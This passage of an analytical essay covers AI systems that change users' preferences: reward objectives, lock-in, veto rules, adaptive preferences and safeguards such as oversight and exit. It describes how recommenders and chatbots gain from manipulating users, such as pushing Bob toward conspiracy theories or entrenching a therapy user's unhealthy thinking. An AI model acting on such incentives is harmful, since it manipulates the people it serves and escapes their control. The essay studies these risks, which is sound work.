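| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Misses later harm |
| Privileged | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick the right version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | No | No | Often allows only inaction |

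Developers already make this choice, usually without discussing it. A recommender trained on clicks over long sessions comes close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A chatbot trained on ratings at the end of each conversation is closer to the final objective. If a company fits a reward model once and then trains a chatbot against it over long simulated conversations, the objective is similar to the initial one. Ordinary RLHF resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, because the annotator judges after reading the whole reply, but it resembles the myopic objective if each reply counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues warn that these matches are rough, partly because real datasets mix judgements from many people, who often rate conversations they took no part in.

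A defender of the real-time objective could say that if Bob's scores are right, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the earlier and later Bob use the same scale. Each Bob could also exaggerate his scores to outweigh the other's if he knew how the system would use them.

They also give an example in which the objective favors influencing a person who would prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. He initially rates inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced he would rate them 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An annotator who came to rate every reply more generously could have the same effect. Comparisons between replies would not reveal this change, because it leaves the gap between options the same, just as the gap in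 the example stays at 5. This failure is therefore more of a risk for systems trained on ratings than for those trained on comparisons.

The final objective gives the system even more freedom. With a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10, each judged by the preferences he ends up with. For Derek, the best policy is to push him into poetry and stop just before the end, presumably because he then gives it up, recovers his old ambition, and approves of the years he hated.

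### How freezing the first preferences locks them in

Judging every outcome by a person's initial preferences seems to remove the system's reason to change them. This works if the company learns Bob's reward function before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if he is already one by then, the best policy by this standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the system would draw him back, overriding what he now wanted.

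Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic example of Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot. The company learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, so the chatbot encourages them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model every few months may not help, because someone whose preferences the chatbot has kept from changing will report the same ones again.

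A robot can also lock in a person's preferences by withholding experience. In a cooking game they describe, players come to enjoy whichever task they do, and one player at first cares only about her score and delivering finished dishes. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, because she might start to enjoy it.

The initial objective can also push people away from their first preferences. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one, and he comes to hate it. Using the preferences he would have developed without the AI doesn't solve this, because he would have stayed ambitious. Privileging one version of him doesn't solve it either if the designers choose the ambitious one.

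### Why shorter horizons do not remove the incentive

In Bob's case, influence under the real-time objective is worthwhile only from the third step, so designers might try to limit how far ahead the system looks. This helps with some kinds of influence. A system that trains on five steps can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and it may not have time to recover the reward it gives up by manipulating.

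For the real-time objective, Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple class of cases, where a person's reward function can change only once and the outcome of each action is certain. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best available without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. This is because the gain accumulates at each step and eventually exceeds the one-time loss from making the change. If a change loses 1,000 points and then gains 1 point a step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

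But some influence brings immediate reward and does harm later, as when clickbait raises engagement today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations afterwards. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not, which is part of why YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could reward another kind of influence, such as encouraging addiction.

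Whether influencing preferences is optimal can vary irregularly with the planning horizon. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, suboptimal with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and suboptimal again with sixteen or more. No horizon is therefore safe in general, and designers would have to know which kinds of influence were possible before they could choose one.

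A system's planning horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time but ranked videos by how much watching they would lead to over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that long-range planning would have found. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that chose each reply to maximize the predicted chance of the user returning next month would have a horizon of about a month.

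### Giving every version of a person a veto

Their own proposal is to allow influence only if every version of the person would welcome the result. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

expected total under R_θ from π ≥ expected total under R_θ from inaction, for every reachable θ

where "reachable" means that some policy could bring the person into that cognitive state. ParetoUD then discards any policy in this group if another one in the group is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

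The rule can allow real change. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the AI to encourage either career but doesn't determine which one.

The original Bob gives 10 to a step without conspiracies and −100 to a step with them, so he considers a policy with even one conspiracy worse than inaction. Judging by the original preferences seems right for Bob, but Diana's numbers are the same, so the trainer may never nudge her, however grateful she would be afterwards.

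The veto becomes stricter as the system becomes more capable of changing people. Suppose that 20 versions of an annotator would rate a more candid chatbot 5 points above inaction, and that a 21st, whom only months of flattery could produce, would rate it 1 point below. The veto rules out the candid chatbot, even if nobody intends to flatter her. A less persuasive system couldn't produce the 21st version, so it would have more freedom to act.

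*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, agrees that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, but it wrongly states that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but it fails ParetoUD whenever another option is better for at least one version and worse for none, as in Taylor's case.

It isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing, either. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as inaction, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. An annotator has to read replies from some system, so a company would have to decide which replies count as inaction. It would then default to those replies whenever a change was vetoed.

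Unanimous approval also doesn't show that the method of influence is acceptable. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can persuade him to aim for three by making him more anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD selects this influence because every version of him prefers the result to inaction. Under several accounts of manipulation, frightening him into it would still be objectionable. Carroll and colleagues mark the case as hard to assess and acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly represent a preference about being influenced.

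### Acceptable trade-offs without a best one

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either add value only where it is unambiguous, and risk doing very little, or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable, and risk getting it wrong. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because friends, teachers and doctors help people whose preferences are changing, and generally do so acceptably without a theory of which self should count. Similarly, people hold reasonable elections despite the impossibility theorems about combining preferences.

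The reply is partly fair. The examples show that each of the eight objectives fails in some case, which doesn't prove that a ninth would fail too, or that the failures are common. The comparison with friends and doctors is weaker. A doctor sees a patient occasionally, answers to colleagues, and can notice when her advice is making things worse. A chatbot may apply one objective to millions of people, and training pushes it towards whatever that objective rewards.

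The problem raised by comparing Bob and Diana is harder to avoid than any single failure, because it applies to every objective that uses only this kind of information. However, the comparison assumes that reward learning would assign the same numbers to both cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant.

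A fuller description could include Pettigrew's weights. If Bob and Diana each give their present self three quarters of the weight, influencing them scores ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50 a step, against 10 for inaction, so the AI should leave both alone. It may influence either of them only if that person gives the changed self more than 55% of the weight. Diana might well do that if she thinks of the energised Diana as who she really is, but Bob almost certainly wouldn't. The weights would then distinguish the two cases, provided that the AI hadn't influenced the weights too.

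Later work also looks beyond the reward numbers for the missing information. *Constructive Alignment* argues that alignment stays underdetermined until designers specify which evolving preferences should count, and that robustness alone can't settle which ones should. Keswani and colleagues think the answer depends on what caused the preferences to change, and that a system that misses legitimate changes will lose some of its users' trust.

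The kidney study showed that choices alone don't reveal what caused a change in preferences, so a designer applying this test has to find out how each person came to change. For Bob, that would include whether he knew what the AI was showing him and why, and whether he could have stopped it.

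## When deliberately changing what people value can be legitimate

If it matters how Bob came to want conspiracy theories, it also matters how other people came to have their current preferences. Someone may insist on bed rest for a bad back because her family always believed in it, or expect little of doctors because she has never met a good one. A company that learns her preferences accurately will learn these too.

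This suggests an argument for changing people's values before learning them. It has three premises:

1. What people want now partly reflects misinformation, deprivation and habit.
2. Systems that learn those wants and serve them will entrench them.
3. People would endorse some of the ways in which their wants could change.

If all three are true, designers might sometimes do better to change what people want first and learn it afterwards.

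### Preferences shaped by hardship and habit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Elster uses a fable to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He dislikes them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet a planner who goes by the fox's preferences would count keeping them from him as no loss to him.

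Nussbaum describes two real cases in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. Jayamma worked at an Indian brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work, and she didn't complain because she thought nothing would change. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said "We are cleaner now", and they wouldn't have chosen to go back.

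A chatbot trained on these women's ratings before the programme would probably not have mentioned the water, and that would have helped keep the subject from coming up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally that anchoring people to their current values may prevent experiences that often change their values.

The first premise doesn't cover every preference that fits a person's circumstances. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming hasn't deceived herself about running. If designers treated all such preferences as damage, they could dismiss almost anything a poor or disabled person said she wanted.

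The third premise has precedents. Kanwal and Tran point out in *Constructive Alignment* that many institutions already shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, much as Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, and health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less.

In *Shaping people's preferences*, Kniess (2024) asks what could justify anti-smoking campaigns, and thinks it more honest to admit that they change what people want. Their defenders often say that governments are only helping smokers do what they already want, since most smokers wish they could quit. But taxes and stigma may have produced some of that regret, and a campaign can likewise make people grateful for it afterwards.

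His own defence starts from the fact that laws, markets and social norms shape preferences whatever a government does. Leaving smoking to the market would mean leaving it to the tobacco industry, which invented much of modern marketing. He concludes that governments should use their influence to protect generic goods, such as health, wealth and freedom, which people need for almost any plan of life. Much of the benefit goes to people who have not yet formed a preference for smoking. Researchers in New Zealand found that 3.1% of people aged 20 to 24 took up smoking, compared with under 1% of those over 34, so a policy that reaches children mostly keeps the preference from forming rather than overriding it.

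A company can also appeal to a generic good to justify helping people understand medical evidence. Teaching annotators to prefer candour to comfort is much harder to defend this way, because people can sensibly live by either. Kniess adds that respect for adults requires influencing them by the least intrusive and most transparent means, and that influence needs more justification when it affects something central to a person's life.

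### Discounting a preference without changing the person

Designers can respond to a defective preference without changing the person who holds it. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Goodin proposes "laundering" preferences, which means refusing to count some of them when making a collective decision. He calls this an input filter. A legal right is usually an output filter, because it blocks certain decisions however many people want them.

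Goodin looks to a person's own preferences for grounds to disregard one of them. The person may have chosen in ignorance, or may be willing to give up a wish to meddle in other people's lives if others do the same. They may wish they didn't have the preference, or it may conflict with their other aims, as when a driver refuses to wear a seat belt although all his plans depend on his health. The fifth ground comes from the reason for counting preferences at all. If we count them out of sympathy for people, we don't have to count a sadist's wish to see people suffer.

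A company could apply this by leaving out ratings that an annotator gave out of spite towards some group. She would keep her view and could go on arguing for it. The company would still have to decide which ratings to exclude, but a mistake would damage the dataset without changing what she values.

The first two premises show at most that designers shouldn't take every preference at face value, not that anyone should change people. However, laundering can only remove or discount preferences that people already have. A planner who discounted the Andhra Pradesh women's contentment with their water would still not know what the women would ask for once they knew more. The case for changing people is therefore strongest where they need new information or experience to form a preference worth learning.

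### How much of the change was the person's own doing?

In *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect both kinds. Designers therefore risk building AI that causes changes it shouldn't, or that prevents changes people ought to be free to make.

On this account, "legitimate" describes how a change came about, as when people call a government legitimate without liking its policies. For example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but they differ in their degree of self-determination, meaning how far the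 person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley, whose video recommendations produce an obsession with jazz over a few weeks, falls somewhere in between.

A person who binds her future self is a difficult case for this criterion. Alice directed the process when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, but once she is hungry she can't redirect it. If she must be able to change course at every moment, the assistant should never have agreed. But if it is enough that a person directed the process at the start, Elsa's cult could defend itself with a signed consent form.

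Alice has a partial answer because she was protecting a value she already had. Someone who enters a year-long retreat to care less about money, and gives up the right to leave, is asking for a new value. Whether that is legitimate seems to depend on how well they could foresee the result, how long the commitment lasts, and whether anyone outside could release them if it went badly. Choosing freely at the start can justify some loss of control later, but it justifies less as the commitment gets longer and the outcome becomes harder to predict.

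A child's education fares worse under the criterion. She didn't choose her school, can't leave it, and has few settled values by which to direct anything. Taken literally, the criterion would make it illegitimate to teach a four-year-old to share. Ammann calls her account provisional and lists parenting and education among the cases she still wants to examine. One possible repair is to ask whether education leaves the child better able to direct her own life later. Learning to read and meeting people who live differently would pass this test, but being drilled to fear every other way of life would fail, even if she grew up contented. The test shouldn't extend to competent adults, because a company could then justify overriding an annotator's wishes by promising to make her more independent later.

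*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, includes rules for separating moral learning from distorted value judgement. A change counts as learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values. A change that follows from correcting a factual mistake is also acceptable. These rules are sensible for reading a conversation, but feeling that a value is one's own may not be enough to show that the change was legitimate, since Elsa would probably say the same about her love of jazz.

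The second danger, blocking good changes, can arise without deception. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people turn a value into an explicit measure, they tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out, as when students pursue grades and lose sight of curiosity. A recruiter who reads job applications may discover that she cares about a quality the firm never listed. If an AI ranks the applicants by the existing list, she has fewer chances to find out. Value collapse could plausibly produce the entrenchment in the second premise, but the support for this comes from examples rather than measurements.

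### Five conditions, and whether anyone can measure them

Kanwal and Tran propose governing how AI systems change people's preferences. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that meet limits on how it may change that person. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values.

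| Condition | What it requires | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between the four layers | How differently each layer would have her act | Eroding a value also removes the conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when she looks back | What she says she would have changed | The influence may have produced her approval |
| Bounded influence | Preferences close to where they would otherwise have gone | Comparison with a baseline | Good changes count against the limit too |
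| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual error | Her forecasts, checked against events | It doesn't cover moral questions |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More care to keep her options open when her preferences are unclear | How far her actions affect what happens next | It is hard to say which options matter |

Inner coherence requires the total disagreement between a person's layers over time to stay below a limit. The difficulty is that Alice's wants and values agree better after the assistant has soothed away her guilt about fast food. The Andhra Pradesh programme increased inner conflict by making women discontented with conditions they had accepted, so a designer who minimised conflict would not have intervened.

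Bounded influence is the condition with the most mathematics. At each time t, designers compare the preferences they expect under the system with those they expect under a baseline, such as no intervention or, for education, a human tutor:

gap(t) = distance between expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

The gaps must add up to no more than a budget B, and each gap must stay below a limit δ. Suppose a course permanently makes an annotator care 10 points more about candour, on a 100-point scale. With monthly measurements, this change uses 120 points of the budget in a year, while a 30-point shock that vanishes after one month uses only 30. Any lasting change, good or bad, eventually uses up a fixed budget.

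Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control the speed of change, but their formula restricts the distance from the baseline. With a limit of 5 points, even a change of 1 point a month would have to stop within about five months. Applying δ to how much that distance grows at each step would fix this. Using expected preferences can also hide influence, because opposite changes cancel out. If a system is equally likely to make someone 30 points more trusting or 30 points less, the expected change is zero, just as the chess-playing system's average effect on its goal was zero.

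Measuring the gap requires knowing how people change without the system. *PRISM-X* (2026) offers a rough starting point. Researchers showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave, and 488 (92%) agreed that the old answer still represented them. When all participants were invited to edit the text until it was right, the average edit was about 57 characters. This suggests that stated preferences about AI change slowly, although agreeing with one's own words is easier than writing them afresh. The participants had also lived through nearly two years of rapid AI adoption, so the results don't show how people change when no AI influences them.

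Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest condition to test. If someone is 60% confident in a true claim, one standard measure of her error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If a conversation raises her confidence to 80%, the error falls to 0.04. Designers would still have to identify which beliefs affect her preferences and which of those beliefs can be checked against reliable answers.

Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect her future, but they give no inequality for it. By the usual measure, a person who can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of control, since 2³ = 8, and a person with two outcomes has 1 bit. But choosing among eight breakfast cereals would then count as more control than choosing between two careers, so someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter.

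Together the conditions distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the reward numbers couldn't do. Conspiracy theories make Bob's factual beliefs less accurate, so the AI isn't allowed to show them to him even if he ends up grateful. Nudging Diana to exercise doesn't mislead her. The conditions help less with the man whom a government nudges into adopting a child. He needn't believe anything false, and he is glad afterwards, so the verdict would depend largely on the size of the budget.

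Kanwal and Tran describe their conditions as one possible set and leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing path includes addiction, discrimination or violence. Designers have the most reason to act in these cases, because the argument from defective preferences is most persuasive there, but the condition that best restrains designers also gives them the least guidance.

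### Asking what people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to leave people as they are and serve the preferences they would have with better information. In an example from LessWrong, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants more than obeying his request does.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends this to humanity. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the desires that converge.

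The steps in this formula differ greatly. Fred needs to know more. Becoming more the person one wished to be depends on one's current wishes, and growing up together could presumably have many different results. Kniess warns that someone may not recognise her reconstructed preferences as her own if they differ too much from her actual ones. He contrasts this with John Stuart Mill's traveller, who is stopped as he is about to cross a broken bridge and immediately accepts the reason.

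There may also be no definite preference to infer. Hausman raises much the same objection to "purified" preferences as Sugden does to latent ones. If an annotator would form one view after reading a patient's story and another after reading a clinical trial, "what she would want if informed" could depend on which she read first.

Inferring what people would want also isn't always more respectful than influencing what they want. Suppose an AI concludes that Jayamma would want equal pay if she were well informed, and pursues it for her while she still sees nothing wrong with earning less than the men. The AI leaves her values unchanged but acts without consulting her. Telling her what the men earn would change her more, but it would leave the decision with her.

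### Letting people deliberate first

Deliberation gives people information and lets them work out for themselves what they would value in light of it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes using a language model to guide people through reflection before learning their preferences. It cites consumer research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs or other perspectives produced more stable answers.

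*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) goes further with a method called moral graph elicitation. The researchers tested it on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A chatbot helped each participant put into words a value that should guide the reply. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation had become wiser. Their judgements form a graph with links from one value to a wiser one, so a value can rise because people consider it wiser than another, not only because many people began with it. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest.

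This result is encouraging for such divisive subjects. It shows that people accepted the process, but it is weaker evidence that their values became wiser. The chatbot that helped them express themselves may also have influenced what they said.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) observes that people asked to write down their values without help often contribute slogans such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values". A slogan may express a considered position or loyalty to a political side, and whoever interprets it can choose the reading. Talking with people about what their slogans mean to them could help to distinguish the two.

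Citizens' panels add discussion with other people. Goodin reports that Thai villagers voted on public works quite differently from how they had said they would, because community concerns mattered more to them once the discussion began. He thinks collective decisions lead people to launder their own preferences, since purely selfish reasons are hard to defend in public. But a villager who stays silent because she fears her neighbours may look just like one they have persuaded. Organisers can also steer a panel through its briefing papers.

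Deliberation is therefore one way of changing people. It meets Ammann's criterion better than a company course does, because participants can question the material and nobody has to decide the conclusion beforehand. It loses that advantage if the organisers rerun the panel until it agrees with them.

Designers then have to decide what to do with the new answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting people's answers when the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the answers merely fluctuate.

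### Who chooses, how far it reaches, and what approval proves

Critics of deliberate influence say that whoever decides what counts as an improvement has already chosen the values. Nussbaum answers a version of this objection, the charge that feminists who challenge women's existing preferences are "brainwashing" them. She replies that tradition and intimidation also shape preferences, so declining to criticise those preferences can favour whoever already has power. She also argues that the political goal should be capability, meaning that women have real opportunities and remain free not to use them.

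Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* argues instead that designers should build an AI to look for what the whole human species would most coherently support on reflection, rather than give it their own values. This would remove the crudest form of the problem, but designers would still choose how the AI simulates reflection and what it does when people fail to converge.

The objection is weak when the aim is something like clean water, which people need whatever else they value. It is much stronger when a company wants users to become more candid, more ambitious or less religious. A company that profits from the change is even more likely to mistake its own interests for its users'.

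The scale of AI's influence is a separate worry. Teachers have different prejudices, so a child who suffers from one teacher's may learn otherwise from the next, but a single developer can spread the same prejudice to millions of people. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment in which altering what 689,003 people saw changed the emotions they expressed. They also cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less varied. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine radiologists who learn from AI annotations and increasingly miss what the AI misses, leaving fewer people able to notice its mistakes.

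Uniform belief is harmless when the belief is true, which supports spreading well-tested facts. Nobody is worse off because almost everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer. If one careful developer refuses to influence anyone, less careful ones may do it instead, as the tobacco companies did, but that is mainly a reason to restrain them. It is harder to justify giving millions of people the same view of how to weigh comfort against candour, because nobody can check the answer and variety may be the only way to discover a mistake.

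People's approval can't settle whether changing their values is legitimate, because influence can produce that approval, as with the nudge to adopt a child. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements in the intended direction, and that the shift persisted for 14 days. As in the other persuasion experiments, people's answers may have changed without their values changing. Still, if the chatbot's developer surveyed those people a week later, some of their agreement would come from the chatbot's influence.

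Approval can still count for something, and it means more when people know how they were influenced, have heard the best case on the other side, and have lived both with and without the change. The Andhra Pradesh women knew life with and without the programme, and could see for themselves whether washing and covering food did any good. Someone who learns about a change only from the system that produced it can't check in the same way.

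### What reversibility, oversight and exit would add

These safeguards matter most when designers might be wrong about what counts as an improvement. A company can't restore a person's old values the way it can quickly restore an old reward model, and she might not want them back. It can, however, change her values gradually, stop when asked, avoid causing her to make decisions she can't undo, and keep a dated record of what she said she wanted. The procedure in *PRISM-X* would work well for reviewing that record. The company would show her the old statement, ask whether she still agrees, and let her edit it. Alice would then at least see her original request before the assistant treated her new contentment as final.

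Independent oversight is one response to the objection about power. An outside body could approve the aim beforehand, look at comparison groups, and publish cases where the influence did harm. It would need members whose income doesn't depend on the company, and the authority to stop a programme. Trivedi and colleagues argue that arrangements lose legitimacy when they bypass the people they affect, so users and annotators should have some say alongside experts. An overseer can share the designers' prejudices, but it has less reason to hide a bad result.

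A right to leave makes an adult's situation more like Daniel's than Elsa's. An annotator should be able to leave a values course without losing her job, and a user should be able to turn off the influence and keep the rest of the product. This right protects people little if every available system teaches the same thing, or if the influence works by removing their desire to leave. Children can't use the right in the same way, so someone else has to be able to withdraw them.

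People who leave also provide evidence, but only if the company keeps counting them. Suppose 100 people begin a programme and 40 drop out because they dislike what it is doing to them. If 54 of the remaining 60 approve, the company can truthfully report 90% approval among those who finished, although only 54% of those who started approved.
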